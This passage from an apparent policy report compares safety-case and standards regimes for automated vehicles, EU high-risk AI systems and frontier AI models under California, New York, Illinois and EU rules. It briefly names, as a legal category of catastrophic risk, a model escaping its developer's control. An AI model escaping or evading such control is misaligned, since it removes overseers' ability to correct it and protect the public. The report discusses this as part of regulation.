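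A fixed requirement suits data recording because investigators need the same information whatever sensors or software the vehicle uses. If each manufacturer could argue for its own format, an authority would struggle to compare two crashes, and a company might record very little. Engineers can check the interface and the fourteen seconds of images without deciding whether the car is safe. The law's safety case requirement also depends on these recordings, because they help authorities test safety cases against events on the road.

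Some rules on the interaction between car and user are similarly direct. For example, when someone tries to switch on an automated feature, the system must immediately indicate whether the feature has switched on, because a person who wrongly believes the car is driving itself is in danger in any make of car.

The ordinary rules on brakes, lights and crash protection still apply, so a manufacturer can't use its safety case to argue that good driving makes seat belts unnecessary. Alongside the new texts, the forum amended roughly 90 existing regulations to work for automated vehicles, including those without a steering wheel or pedals.

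### The European Union's earlier rules

The European Union has had a similar system since 2022, when it adopted Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 on fully automated vehicles. The recitals published on EUR-Lex describe a safety management system, criteria for judging results from simulation, and reports on vehicles in use. Authorities also assess the manufacturer's "safety concept", which is a safety case in most respects, to see whether it addresses the relevant traffic scenarios, hazards and risks.

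The EU regulation comes closer than the UN rules to stating how much risk is acceptable. Manufacturers must define their own acceptance criteria, but a footnote gives an indicative figure of one death per 10 million hours of operation. The figure isn't binding, which is understandable given how long it would take to verify. To show with 95 percent confidence that a vehicle meets it, a manufacturer would need about 30 million hours of driving without a single death. A fleet of 1,000 vehicles, each running ten hours a day, would take more than eight years to drive that much. If the manufacturer changed the software substantially in the meantime, it would also have to argue that the earlier hours still counted.

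The figure remains useful as a target within a safety case. A manufacturer can divide it among different kinds of accident and argue for each part separately, using simulation, component tests and data on crashes involving human drivers. An authority can examine this allocation of risk more easily than a bare statement that the vehicle is safe enough.

In 2026 the European Commission amended the regulation to bring it closer to the UN rules and to allow approval of unlimited numbers of cars with automated valet parking. Before lifting the limit, it added technical requirements and validation through selected scenarios, because such cars operate only in parking areas and at very low speed. More detailed rules are sensible here because a car park presents far fewer situations than a city, so regulators have a better chance of listing the ones that matter.

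### Britain's statement of safety principles

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle with type approval also needs authorisation from the Secretary of State for Transport before it can drive itself on public roads. Section 1 requires the vehicle to be capable of travelling autonomously, safely and legally. When judging whether it is, the minister must have "particular regard" to a statement of safety principles. The minister must then assess the performance of authorised vehicles every year.

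The Act requires the principles to aim for vehicles that are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for better road safety overall. The Department for Transport published a draft for consultation in June 2026. Its ten principles include obeying traffic law, responding to hazards early, driving predictably and staying within the vehicle's design limits. Another is that vehicles should avoid disproportionately increasing the risk to one group of road users, so a manufacturer couldn't justify more injuries to cyclists by pointing to fewer injuries to passengers.

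The department chose the lower of the two levels the Act permits, equivalence with careful and competent drivers. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence thought this unambitious. The department replied that nobody had defined a higher level in measurable terms, and that going beyond the UN rules would probably delay vehicles that could save lives. It also pointed out that careful and competent drivers are safer than the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk or distracted.

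The department cites research by Waymo, an American robotaxi company, as evidence that self-driving vehicles can be safer than the average human driver. Over 56.7 million miles with nobody behind the wheel, Waymo's cars had 85 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers would have had. This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars were safer than the average driver on the roads where they drove. It doesn't by itself show that they match a careful and competent driver, and the department accepts that other companies' vehicles, or future British ones, may perform differently.

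The department also considered a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have. It decided against one because early British fleets would be too small to produce statistically significant results. Collision rates vary between types of road, and police records in some areas have been unreliable. The minister also has to decide whether to authorise a vehicle before its crash statistics arrive.

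The draft relies on behaviour that assessors can observe. Two British agencies have adapted the framework that examiners use to assess human drivers, initially for pilot schemes. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar approach for automated lane-keeping, where the benchmark would be the proficiency of a driver qualified to start training as an examiner.

A driving test is less reliable for software than for people. An examiner who watches a person handle three junctions can reasonably assume that they will manage a fourth, but software may handle thousands and then fail at one because of low sunlight or an unusual road marking. Observed behaviour is therefore good evidence of ordinary competence, but it reveals little about rare failures, which need the deeper analysis in a safety case.

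In Britain, HORIBA MIRA (2023), an engineering company that led a study for the department, had already recommended that manufacturers of low-speed automated vehicles submit a safety case report to the regulator. It advised against prescriptive approval rules for these vehicles because the technology was changing quickly and there was no standardised way to assure its safety. If Britain applies Regulation No. 185, the safety case will be part of type approval, which comes before the minister considers authorisation.

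The Act also makes it an offence for a company responsible for an authorised vehicle to give the regulator false or misleading information relevant to safety, or to withhold such information. The Nimrod affair showed the need for this protection, which makes it much riskier to leave a failed test out of a safety case.

### The American bill

The United States helped write the global text but will have trouble copying it into law. Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which are binding regulations despite their name, must be objective so that a manufacturer can test its own vehicle and certify the result. A duty to drive like a competent and careful person doesn't fit that model. Sidley says the United States will almost certainly not adopt the UN wording, although the text may influence American regulators and companies.

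Representative Bob Latta introduced H.R. 7390, the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, in February. As introduced, the bill would create a separate duty by banning manufacturers from selling a vehicle with an automated driving system unless they had a safety case for it. NHTSA could set "objective content requirements" for these safety cases.

That phrase reconciles the safety case with the American preference for objective rules, because an official can check objectively whether a document contains a hazard analysis, a description of the operational design domain and the results of track tests. Deciding whether the hazard analysis is any good, however, requires judgement. If NHTSA checked only that the required items were present, a manufacturer could pass with a document that was complete but unconvincing.

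The bill would require manufacturers to give NHTSA the safety case only on request. The Center for Auto Safety, a consumer advocacy group, objects to this. A manufacturer could put a vehicle on sale before anyone outside the company had read the argument for its safety, and a weakness in that argument might be discovered only after the vehicle hit a pedestrian. An offshore operator, by contrast, has to wait for the regulator to accept its safety case. The power to request the document would still have some value, because NHTSA could demand it after a suspicious crash and compare it with what happened. A manufacturer that expected this would have a reason to take more care.

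Two submissions on the UN text suggest alternatives. Consumer Reports wants NHTSA to evaluate safety cases itself or require independent experts to do so, and warns that they could otherwise become "unreviewed self-attestations". The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (AAMVA, 2026) recommends that manufacturers submit safety data for approval in advance, with independent review and public summaries that protect confidential information. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation is sceptical of outside review, arguing that third parties may lack the technical capacity to assess self-driving systems across complex real-world scenarios, and that a review of a company's processes is subjective whoever does it.

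The industry's doubts about reviewers' capacity are fair, but they are a reason to give reviewers more expertise and time, not to leave the manufacturer as the only judge. A modest version of the bill could require every manufacturer to file its safety case before sale, without having to wait for approval. NHTSA would then know which safety cases existed and could assign its few specialists to the vehicles that looked most dangerous.

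For now, the agency is working on voluntary guidance. It opened a year-long consultation on 31 July 2026, and one of the proposed chapters covers safety cases.

### A standard for what the safety case must address

If NHTSA gained the power to prescribe what a safety case contains, it could start from UL 4600, the American standard for autonomous products. UL 4600 lists many matters that a safety case should address, without prescribing any particular sensor or algorithm.

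The standard does this through prompts, which are topics the author has to consider. They come in four grades. The author must address every mandatory prompt, and can leave out a required prompt only if it is inherently incompatible with the product, such as a prompt about the driver's seat in a vehicle without one. The author can depart from a highly recommended prompt by giving a sound reason, and recommended prompts are optional.

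Suppose a prompt concerns dirty sensors. One manufacturer might fit small wipers and present tests showing that they clear mud within two seconds. Another might use overlapping sensors and argue that any two are enough for the vehicle to stop safely. The maker of the town shuttle might have staff clean the sensors every hour and program the vehicle to stop if visibility drops. Each design addresses the prompt but needs different evidence, and a fixed requirement for wipers would have suited only the first manufacturer.

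UL 4600 also requires independent assessment of the safety case and the use of safety performance indicators, measurements that show whether the case's claims remain true in service. If the shuttle's safety case claims that mud blocks a sensor less than once in 1,000 hours, the operator can count the blockages. Fifteen in the first 1,000 hours would disprove the claim before anyone was hurt, and the manufacturer would have to change the design or the argument.

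*PAS 1881:2020* (2020), a narrower standard from the British standards body BSI, specifies requirements for the operational safety cases of automated vehicle trials. A trial's safety case can rely on precautions, such as a trained safety driver and a closed-off street, that will no longer be in place when the vehicle goes on sale. A manufacturer that reused the safety case for approval would have to replace those parts of the argument.

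A regulator could make UL 4600's prompts compulsory and still leave manufacturers free to choose their designs. It would then need assessors who can recognise a bad answer. A manufacturer could answer the prompt about dirty sensors by citing 500 trouble-free runs on a dry track in July, and an assessor who only used a checklist would mark the topic as covered.

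## European standards for high-risk AI systems

The self-driving vehicle rules cover one kind of product, while the EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, applies a single list of requirements to many kinds of AI system that it classes as high-risk. Examples in the European Commission's *AI Act* include software that sorts job applications, scores exams or assesses credit, and AI used in robot-assisted surgery. The Act leaves most of the technical detail to harmonised standards. Those standards are more than a year late, and the EU has postponed the duties they were meant to support.

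A system can be high-risk in two ways. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, such as hiring, education and biometric identification. Annex I lists EU product laws on goods such as toys, lifts and medical devices. An AI safety component in one of these goods is high-risk if the product law requires an outside body to assess the product.

### From a legal requirement to a presumption of conformity

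Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act contain the essential requirements. The provider, usually the company that develops the system and sells it under its own name, has to manage risks, use suitable data, keep technical documentation and make the system record its operation. It also has to inform users, allow for human oversight and achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Most of these duties are general. For example, the Act doesn't specify how accurate a CV-sorting tool has to be.

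Standards are supposed to fill that gap in five steps:

1. The Commission sends a request to CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies for general and electrical subjects.
2. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, drafts the standards, and national standards bodies comment and vote on them.
3. The Commission checks each finished standard against the Act. If it is satisfied, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal.
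4. Under Article 40, a system that meets the cited standard then gains the presumption of conformity.
5. The provider completes the conformity assessment that Article 43 prescribes and can put the system on the market.

Commission officials attend the committee's meetings but don't draft the text, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. An annex to each cited standard matches the standard's clauses to the Act's requirements, so a provider can see which requirements the presumption of conformity covers.

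Article 41 lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself if the standards bodies refuse a request, miss the deadline or deliver something inadequate, and no suitable standard is likely to appear within a reasonable time. These specifications give the same presumption of conformity as harmonised standards, but they are harder to depart from, because a provider that doesn't follow them has to justify that its own solution is at least equivalent.

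### Complying without the standards

A provider that doesn't use harmonised standards has to describe in detail, in its technical documentation, how it meets each requirement, and list any other standards it applied. Suppose the maker of the CV-sorting tool finds that it wrongly rejects 6 percent of qualified men and 9 percent of qualified women. A standard could specify how to measure such a gap and how many applications to test. Without one, the maker has to choose a method, defend it, and explain either what it did to close the gap or why the remaining gap is acceptable.

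The consequences of departing from the standards depend on the type of system. For most Annex III uses, including hiring, the provider assesses its own system whether or not it follows any standard. A provider of biometric identification can do so only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications. Otherwise it needs a notified body, an outside organisation that a national authority has approved to carry out these assessments.

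Some of the product laws listed in Annex I of the AI Act let a manufacturer assess its product in-house if it follows the relevant harmonised standards. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, keeps that option for a product containing high-risk AI only if the manufacturer has also applied AI standards or common specifications covering all the requirements in Articles 9 to 15. Until those standards or specifications exist, a toy maker whose product has a high-risk AI component must pay for an outside assessment, however good its own evidence is.

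The same regulation treats machinery separately, including any warehouse robot with a high-risk AI component. The Commission must add equivalent AI requirements to the EU's machinery law, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery has its own AI standards, a robot maker can use those written for the AI Act to gain a presumption of conformity under the machinery law.

### How close the provider's file comes to a safety case

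Under Article 11, the technical documentation must "demonstrate" that the system complies. Article 9 comes closer to requiring a safety case. It requires the provider to identify known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse, and to reduce them until the remaining risk is "judged to be acceptable". The provider must test the system against metrics and thresholds it defined beforehand, and repeat the process throughout the system's life.

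| Part of a safety case | Nearest equivalent in the AI Act | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The system meets the Act's requirements, including acceptable remaining risk | A single claim that the system is safe enough for its use |
| Context of use | Intended purpose and foreseeable misuse | Little |
| Evidence | Test reports, metrics and descriptions of the data | A duty to report the evidence that counts most strongly against the claim |
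| Argument | The rationale for the main design choices | Explicit reasoning from each test result to the claim |
| Revision | A monitoring plan and a record of changes | Set dates for reviewing the whole argument |
| Outside review | A notified body, for some biometric systems and products | Any review before sale for most Annex III uses |

A conscientious provider could put a real safety case in this file, but another could fill in every heading, report the 6 and 9 percent figures and add one sentence judging the risk acceptable. For a hiring tool, no outsider has to review that judgment before the tool starts rejecting applicants. Authorities can demand the file later, but by then the provider has little reason to look for faults in it.

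Small companies may supply the documentation on a simplified form, and the 2026 regulation extended this option to somewhat larger companies. This saves them money, but it could weaken the documentation if the Commission's form has no room for the reasoning behind a company's answers.

### Why the standards were late

The Commission made its request in May 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025). CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline. In June 2025 the Commission updated the request and extended the deadline to August, which they also missed.

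The first timetable was optimistic. The EU didn't publish the final Act until July 2024, so the committee spent fourteen months drafting standards for a law whose wording could still change. The request covered ten areas, from data quality to human oversight. Adopting existing international standards would have been quicker, but they didn't always fit the Act. For example, the European Commission decided that ISO/IEC 42001 has different goals and definitions from the quality management system the Act requires, and asked for a new standard.

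In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC took exceptional measures to finish the standards sooner. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that they asked JTC 21 to set up small drafting groups of experts who were already active. They also allowed a draft to skip its final vote if national bodies supported it at the earlier public enquiry. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), the committee would then address comments from the enquiry only in the standard's next version.

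Under this shortcut, a trade union could point out at the enquiry that a test overlooks disabled applicants, and the standard could still gain legal effect uncorrected. CEN and CENELEC reply that the measure is temporary and that the enquiry remains open to everyone. That defence is reasonable for a minor error but weaker where the disputed clause affects who gets a job interview.

### The first standard

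The first standard to appear was EN 18286, on quality management systems. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July 2026. A standard gives a presumption of conformity only once it is cited in the Official Journal. The Commission cited EN 18286 there on 14 October, through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation.

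The benefit of EN 18286 to a provider is less certain. Article 17 requires a quality management system, but the European Commission described the presumption in its revised request as covering Articles 9 to 15. Smith wrote in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that the draft would "hopefully" confer a presumption for Article 17. Even if it does, the standard, like ISO/IEC 42001, covers how a company organises its work and not what it sells.

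No cited standard yet covers the system itself. The other standards were still in development in late October, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service. The risk management standard is the most relevant to safety cases, and CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) lists it as a draft sent out for enquiry in May 2026. EN 18286 took about a year to get from enquiry to the Official Journal. At the same pace, the risk management standard would be published there in about May 2027. It could easily take longer, because deciding which risks to people's rights are acceptable is more contentious than deciding how a company should keep its records.

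The standards bodies face more scrutiny and possibly new rules. On 27 November, the European Ombudsman called for more openness about how they work, in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The Commission has also proposed replacing the general EU law on standardisation (Adach, 2026, *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*). Article 40 relies on that law for how the Commission requests and cites standards.

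### The proposal to make the law wait

The main duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III uses and a year later for Annex I products. In November 2025, with no standards ready, the Commission proposed making the start dates depend on them. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026) explains that the duties would have started six months (Annex III) or twelve months (Annex I) after the Commission confirmed that standards or other suitable tools were available. Without that confirmation, they would have started on 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I.

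If the Commission had given its confirmation on 2 March 2027, hiring tools would have had to comply from 2 September 2027 and lifts with AI safety components from 2 March 2028. A developer planning a product in 2026 could not have known either date.

Business groups disagreed about the idea. SME United, which represents small firms, wanted the link to standards because its members depend on them for practical guidance. Telecommunications companies wanted a full year after the standards were in place. The Computer & Communications Industry Association also wanted a delay but preferred fixed dates. Campaign groups and many individual respondents saw no need to revise the timetable.

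In a joint opinion adopted on 20 January 2026, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor supported the general aim of making the Act easier to implement, but were concerned about postponing core protections while AI was changing so quickly. They also opposed a plan to stop registering systems that providers had decided were not high-risk. The plan would have made providers' mistaken decisions harder to notice.

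Another objection to a floating date is that it gives companies some influence over when their own duties begin. Companies supply many of the experts who write standards, and if the law starts only when the standards are ready, anyone who would rather not comply benefits from a slow committee. The Commission's latest possible start dates would have limited the delay to sixteen months.

The European Parliament and Council adopted the amending regulation on 8 July 2026, and it took effect on 27 July, six days before the high-risk duties were originally due to begin. They dropped the proposed link between the start of the duties and the standards. Instead, they adopted the latest start dates the Commission had proposed as fixed dates, 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I. Developers now know when the duties begin, but the standards may not be ready by December 2027, and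 lawmakers could then come under pressure to postpone again.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU has only gained time. Raposo thinks the underlying problem is that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. On that view, the delay doesn't solve the problem, and better standards would only partly solve it.

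The delay will also have a lasting effect, because the Act's high-risk requirements don't apply to a system already on the market on the start date unless its design later changes significantly. The amended text clarifies that this exemption covers later units of the same type and model. A company that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 can therefore keep selling it for years without meeting the requirements, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The company also has a reason not to change the design, since a redesign that removed most of the gap between men and women could make the tool subject to all the high-risk requirements.

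### Products that change after sale

Critics often object that the Act borrows its method from product safety law, which was developed for goods with fixed properties. A lift usually changes little in the six months after its assessment, but an AI model may be updated several times in that period. An AI agent, which carries out tasks by using other software, can also behave differently because a customer has connected it to a new tool. An assessment of such a system may therefore no longer describe the system in use.

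Suppose the CV-sorting tool becomes a hiring agent built on another company's language model. The provider tests it in March. In May the supplier updates the model, and in June a customer gives the agent access to email so that it can question applicants. The March tests show little about whether the agent will ask women about their plans to have children.

Defenders of the Act can point out that its requirements continue after a system is sold. The provider must manage risks throughout the system's life and monitor the system in use. Under Article 43, a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment. If a system keeps learning after sale, changes that the provider described in advance don't count as substantial. For a hiring tool, however, the provider decides which changes to describe, and no regulator has to approve them.

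The law also requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of a model inside it to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs. The 2026 regulation made breaches of this duty punishable by fines. The law doesn't expressly require the supplier to announce updates, but a careful provider would insist on notice, because it can hardly manage risks without knowing that the model has changed.

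Agents are harder to fit into the standards. Lawmakers have acknowledged them in one place, the new list of technologies for which notified bodies can seek approval, where agents are the example given for the category of "emerging" AI. The list helps an authority check whether an assessor has the right expertise, but it doesn't cover how to test a system whose possible actions depend on what each customer connects to it. None of the ten areas in the Commission's request is specific to agents either, although those on risk management and human oversight apply to them.

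The criticism therefore applies most strongly to a standard that certifies an agent's behaviour from one set of tests. A standard could be more useful if it specified what should trigger new tests, such as a new model version or a new tool, and what the provider must record between tests. The provider would then have to explain why the agent stays safe within those limits. For example, the hiring agent's provider might block email access until it had tested the questions the agent asks applicants.

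### Whether the standards or the waiting caused the problem

Three and a half years after the request, providers still have no cited standard for any of the requirements in Articles 9 to 15. Part of the delay comes from committees working by consensus, and faster methods have meant postponing some of the objections. But the standards bodies also started before the law was final, worked on ten subjects at once, and had to replace international documents that didn't fit. So the slow first edition doesn't show that standards can't keep up with AI, or that these will be useless when they arrive.

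The delay is better evidence that a law should not wait for its standards. Harmonised standards are voluntary, so the duties could legally have started in August 2026 without them. Providers would have had to justify their own solutions, which the Act already allows. Many would have done this badly at first, but authorities would have had real files to examine, and the committee could have learned from those files which tests worked.

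There were good reasons for some postponement. Several countries had been slow to set up the authorities that enforce the Act. Without standards, a small company might have spent heavily on a method that an official later rejected. The lack of standards would also have pushed some manufacturers towards outside assessment. The Commission could have reduced these problems with common specifications, but lawmakers listed those as late too.

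The Commission estimated that the new timetable would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million a year. It did not carry out a separate impact assessment, arguing that the amendments were technical. Such an assessment would normally have weighed that saving against the harm to people whom a hiring or credit tool wrongly rejects in the meantime.

Lawmakers could also have delayed only the requirements for which providers and authorities most needed a common test. Keeping logs, documenting known limitations and reporting serious incidents don't depend on a finished standard for accuracy, so those duties could have started on time.

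Regulators could still use the extra time to learn, as the British offshore regulator learned from the first safety cases during its own transition period. By August 2027, European countries must each open at least one "regulatory sandbox" where developers can test AI systems under official supervision. An authority could use its sandbox to review a few complete risk management files before December 2027, whether or not the standards are ready.

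## Laws that rely on frontier developers' own safety frameworks

The European Commission has requested standards for high-risk AI systems, though they are late. By October 2026 it had not requested any for general-purpose models, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service. The American states that regulate these models also have no agreed technical standard to refer to. Lawmakers in the EU and these states have therefore relied on developers' own frontier AI frameworks. Each developer describes in its framework how it assesses and limits severe risks from its most capable models, and lawmakers expect the developer to follow that framework.

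A framework describes a method that the developer applies to all its frontier models, whereas a safety case argues that one model is safe enough. Suppose a developer's framework includes a test of whether a model helps people make biological weapons. Novices attempt a harmless laboratory procedure, half of them with the new model and half with only a search engine. The developer promises to add safeguards if the group with the model completes at least twice as many steps as the other group. That group completes 1.8 times as many, so the developer follows its framework when it releases the model without extra safeguards. In a safety case, it would also have to argue that a model with a score of 1.8 is safe to release, and defend the limit of 2.

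### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025. A year earlier, Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. No later state bill has revived that requirement, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies. An analysis written for the California Legislature describes SB 53 as much narrower and "very light-touch".

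The Act applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). A developer that uses 8 × 10^25 operations for the original training and 3 × 10^25 for fine-tuning therefore has a frontier model, although neither stage would exceed the threshold alone. Most of the duties fall on "large frontier developers", whose annual revenue, including affiliates, exceeds $500 million.

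A large developer must write, publish, implement and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The Act defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident has to involve one of three things:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
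- a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight
- a model escaping the control of its developer or user

The developer must describe in the framework how it approaches ten subjects, including the thresholds it uses to recognise dangerous capabilities, the safeguards it applies, its use of outside assessors, the security of its unreleased models and the risks from using models inside the company. The Act doesn't set any of the thresholds. It defines how much harm counts as catastrophic but not how unlikely that harm must be, so two developers could tolerate very different risks and both comply.

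#### The duty to address standards

One of the ten subjects is how the developer incorporates "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". The Act doesn't name any standard or require the developer to follow one. A developer could comply by writing one sentence saying that it uses ISO/IEC 42001, the standard on managing AI work, but that sentence wouldn't help anyone judge its biological test. It would be more useful for the developer to state which parts of a standard it follows, where it departs from them and why.

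Following a standard also brings no presumption of conformity. But a developer that promises in its framework to follow a standard is legally bound to do so, because breaching its own framework violates the Act. A voluntary standard can therefore become enforceable against one company while remaining optional for its competitors, which gives developers a reason to keep such promises vague.

The Act gives an outside document more weight in one area, the reporting of critical safety incidents. California's Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal law or guidance document whose reporting requirements are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer that declares that it intends to use the federal document satisfies the state's reporting rules as far as it meets the federal ones. If it breaches the federal document, it also breaches the California Act. This arrangement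 works because officials can compare two reporting deadlines, but they would find it much harder to decide whether two ways of testing for biological risk are equivalent.

#### Reports before release

A frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model. The report must cover basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the involvement of outside evaluators and the other steps it took under its framework. The developer can include all this in the model's system card, a technical document that many developers already publish.

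The same duty applies to a "substantially modified" version of an existing model. The developer explains in its framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial, so it largely controls when it has to report again. A company that updates its model every month has an incentive to define "substantial" narrowly.

The developer in the biological example would have to summarise the trial and its result. It could report that the model stayed below the threshold, which would give readers more information than they have about many unregulated products. But the Act does not require the developer to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, and no official has to approve the report before release.

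Developers may redact information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. They must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. The public doesn't see those summaries.

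#### Breaking or changing the framework

The state attorney general can sue a large developer for failing to comply with its own framework. The penalty depends on severity and cannot exceed $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold. The same limit applies to missing documents, unreported incidents and materially false statements about risk or compliance. Reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt.

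British offshore operators are bound by their safety cases in much the same way, but only after the regulator has accepted them. In California the developer alone decides what to promise. If it promises to run the biological trial before every release, skipping the trial is a clear breach. The attorney general would struggle to prove a breach if the developer had written only that it "may consider" a trial "as appropriate".

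A developer can also change its promises. It must review the framework at least once a year, and it has 30 days after a material change to publish the new version with a justification. Suppose the developer raises its threshold from 2 to 3 on 1 March and releases a model that scores 2.5 the next day. It could wait until 31 March to publish the change. The attorney general might argue that the old framework still applied on 2 March, but the Act doesn't settle the point. The law could remove this doubt by requiring developers to publish a weaker commitment before it takes effect, except in emergencies.

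SB 53 requires a developer to disclose a method, follow it and summarise the results. A developer could also attach a safety case for each model, but the law doesn't require one.

#### The yearly review of definitions

The threshold of 10^26 operations could become a poor measure of danger. If, for example, developers halved the computing needed for a given ability every year, a model that needed 10^26 operations in 2025 would need only a quarter as many in 2027, and a newcomer could build an equally capable model without being covered. A much lower threshold would cover too many models. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that setting the boundary too broadly will impose unnecessary regulation on relatively benign models.

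By 1 January 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". It must consider scientific developments, accepted standards and any thresholds in federal law, and aim for definitions that a company can apply before it starts training and that outsiders can verify. A definition based on dangerous abilities would track risk more closely but give companies less notice, because a company knows its computing budget in advance but learns what a model can do only after training it.

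The department can only recommend changes, and the legislature has to pass them. This protects developers from sudden changes in who is covered, but a new kind of model could stay outside the law for a year or more. The EU reacts faster because its AI Office can designate a model below the usual threshold as posing systemic risk. CSIS reports that an early version of SB 53 offered a compromise: the attorney general would have reported on risks from smaller developers but would have needed new legislation to cover them.

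### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, signed in December 2025, closely resembles California's SB 53 in its final version. It uses the same computing and revenue thresholds and requires large developers to publish a framework. The main difference is the deadline for reporting a critical safety incident, which is normally 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Both states shorten this to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

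New York lawmakers considered requiring outside evaluation but dropped the requirement after strong opposition. California added a similar requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote. Both laws require developers to disclose whether they used outside evaluators, but don't require them to use any.

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The Act copies California's requirements for a safety framework, transparency reports and summaries of internal risk, and adds an annual audit by an independent third party. It also covers auditors' access and the publication of results, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Developers must report critical incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, as described in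 the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026).

The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its framework and audit requirements start a year later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have in effect created a national baseline, because developers sell frontier models everywhere. If so, the Illinois audit will also matter in other states.

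Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes the state's audit requirement as the first compulsory annual compliance audit for large frontier developers in the United States. The audit makes a developer's promises more credible, but it does not require them to be more demanding. In the example, a compliance auditor could confirm that the developer ran its biological trial properly and that the result was 1.8, but judging whether 2 was a sensible threshold would take a different kind of review.

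The three laws require developers to report incidents but don't specify what investigation should follow or what evidence to keep, as LaRoche (2026) points out in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*. The UN's self-driving vehicle rules, by contrast, require a recorder in every vehicle. Without comparable logs, a regulator may learn that a model escaped its controls but not whether the developer's assumptions were wrong or its staff ignored them.

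### The European code of practice

The EU AI Act places its heaviest duties for general-purpose AI on developers of models that pose "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses this risk if training it took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold of 10^26. In May 2026, the research group Epoch AI, cited by CSIS, estimated that three models were above the American threshold and about fifteen more were between the two. The true numbers may be higher because developers often keep their training figures secret.

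Developers of these models have to evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act describes the duties broadly and leaves the detail to a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. Independent experts drafted the code, with comments from companies, campaign groups and governments. Its safety and security chapter covers the systemic risks.

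A company that signs the code agrees to write a framework and give it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The framework must set out criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable, including measurable tiers of risk where possible. The company then applies the criteria to each model, allowing a safety margin for errors and for later improvements in the model's abilities. If the risk is not acceptable, the company must not go ahead until it has reduced the risk.

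#### The model report

For each model, the company also sends the AI Office a report, normally by the time the model goes on the market. The report describes the model, the risks the company investigated, the tests it ran and the safeguards it adopted. Most importantly, the company must justify in detail why the remaining systemic risks are acceptable and identify the foreseeable conditions that would invalidate that justification.

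Besides reporting a score of 1.8, the developer in the biological example would have to explain why a model with that score doesn't give a would-be attacker too much help, why volunteers in a trial resemble such a person, and how large its safety margin is. It might also state its assumption that users can't connect the model to specialised biological software. If someone published an easy way to do so, the developer and the AI Office would know which part of the argument had failed.

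This report comes close to a safety case because it contains a claim, evidence, an argument and conditions of use for a particular model. However, the company chooses its own acceptance criteria, and nobody has to approve the report before the model's release. The Commission can question the report afterwards and, since August 2026, can also fine the company up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

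The code requires a company to update a model report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the report's justification has been materially undermined, for example because the model has gained new tools or testers have found new abilities. This requirement relies on the company to notice and admit that its justification has weakened. The company must also reassess its framework at least once a year, and it normally has to update the reports for its most capable models at least every six months.

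#### Other ways to comply

A developer doesn't have to sign the code and can instead show the Commission by other adequate means that it complies with the AI Act. Signatories also have some freedom, because the code recognises that a company may find a more efficient way to achieve equal or better safety.

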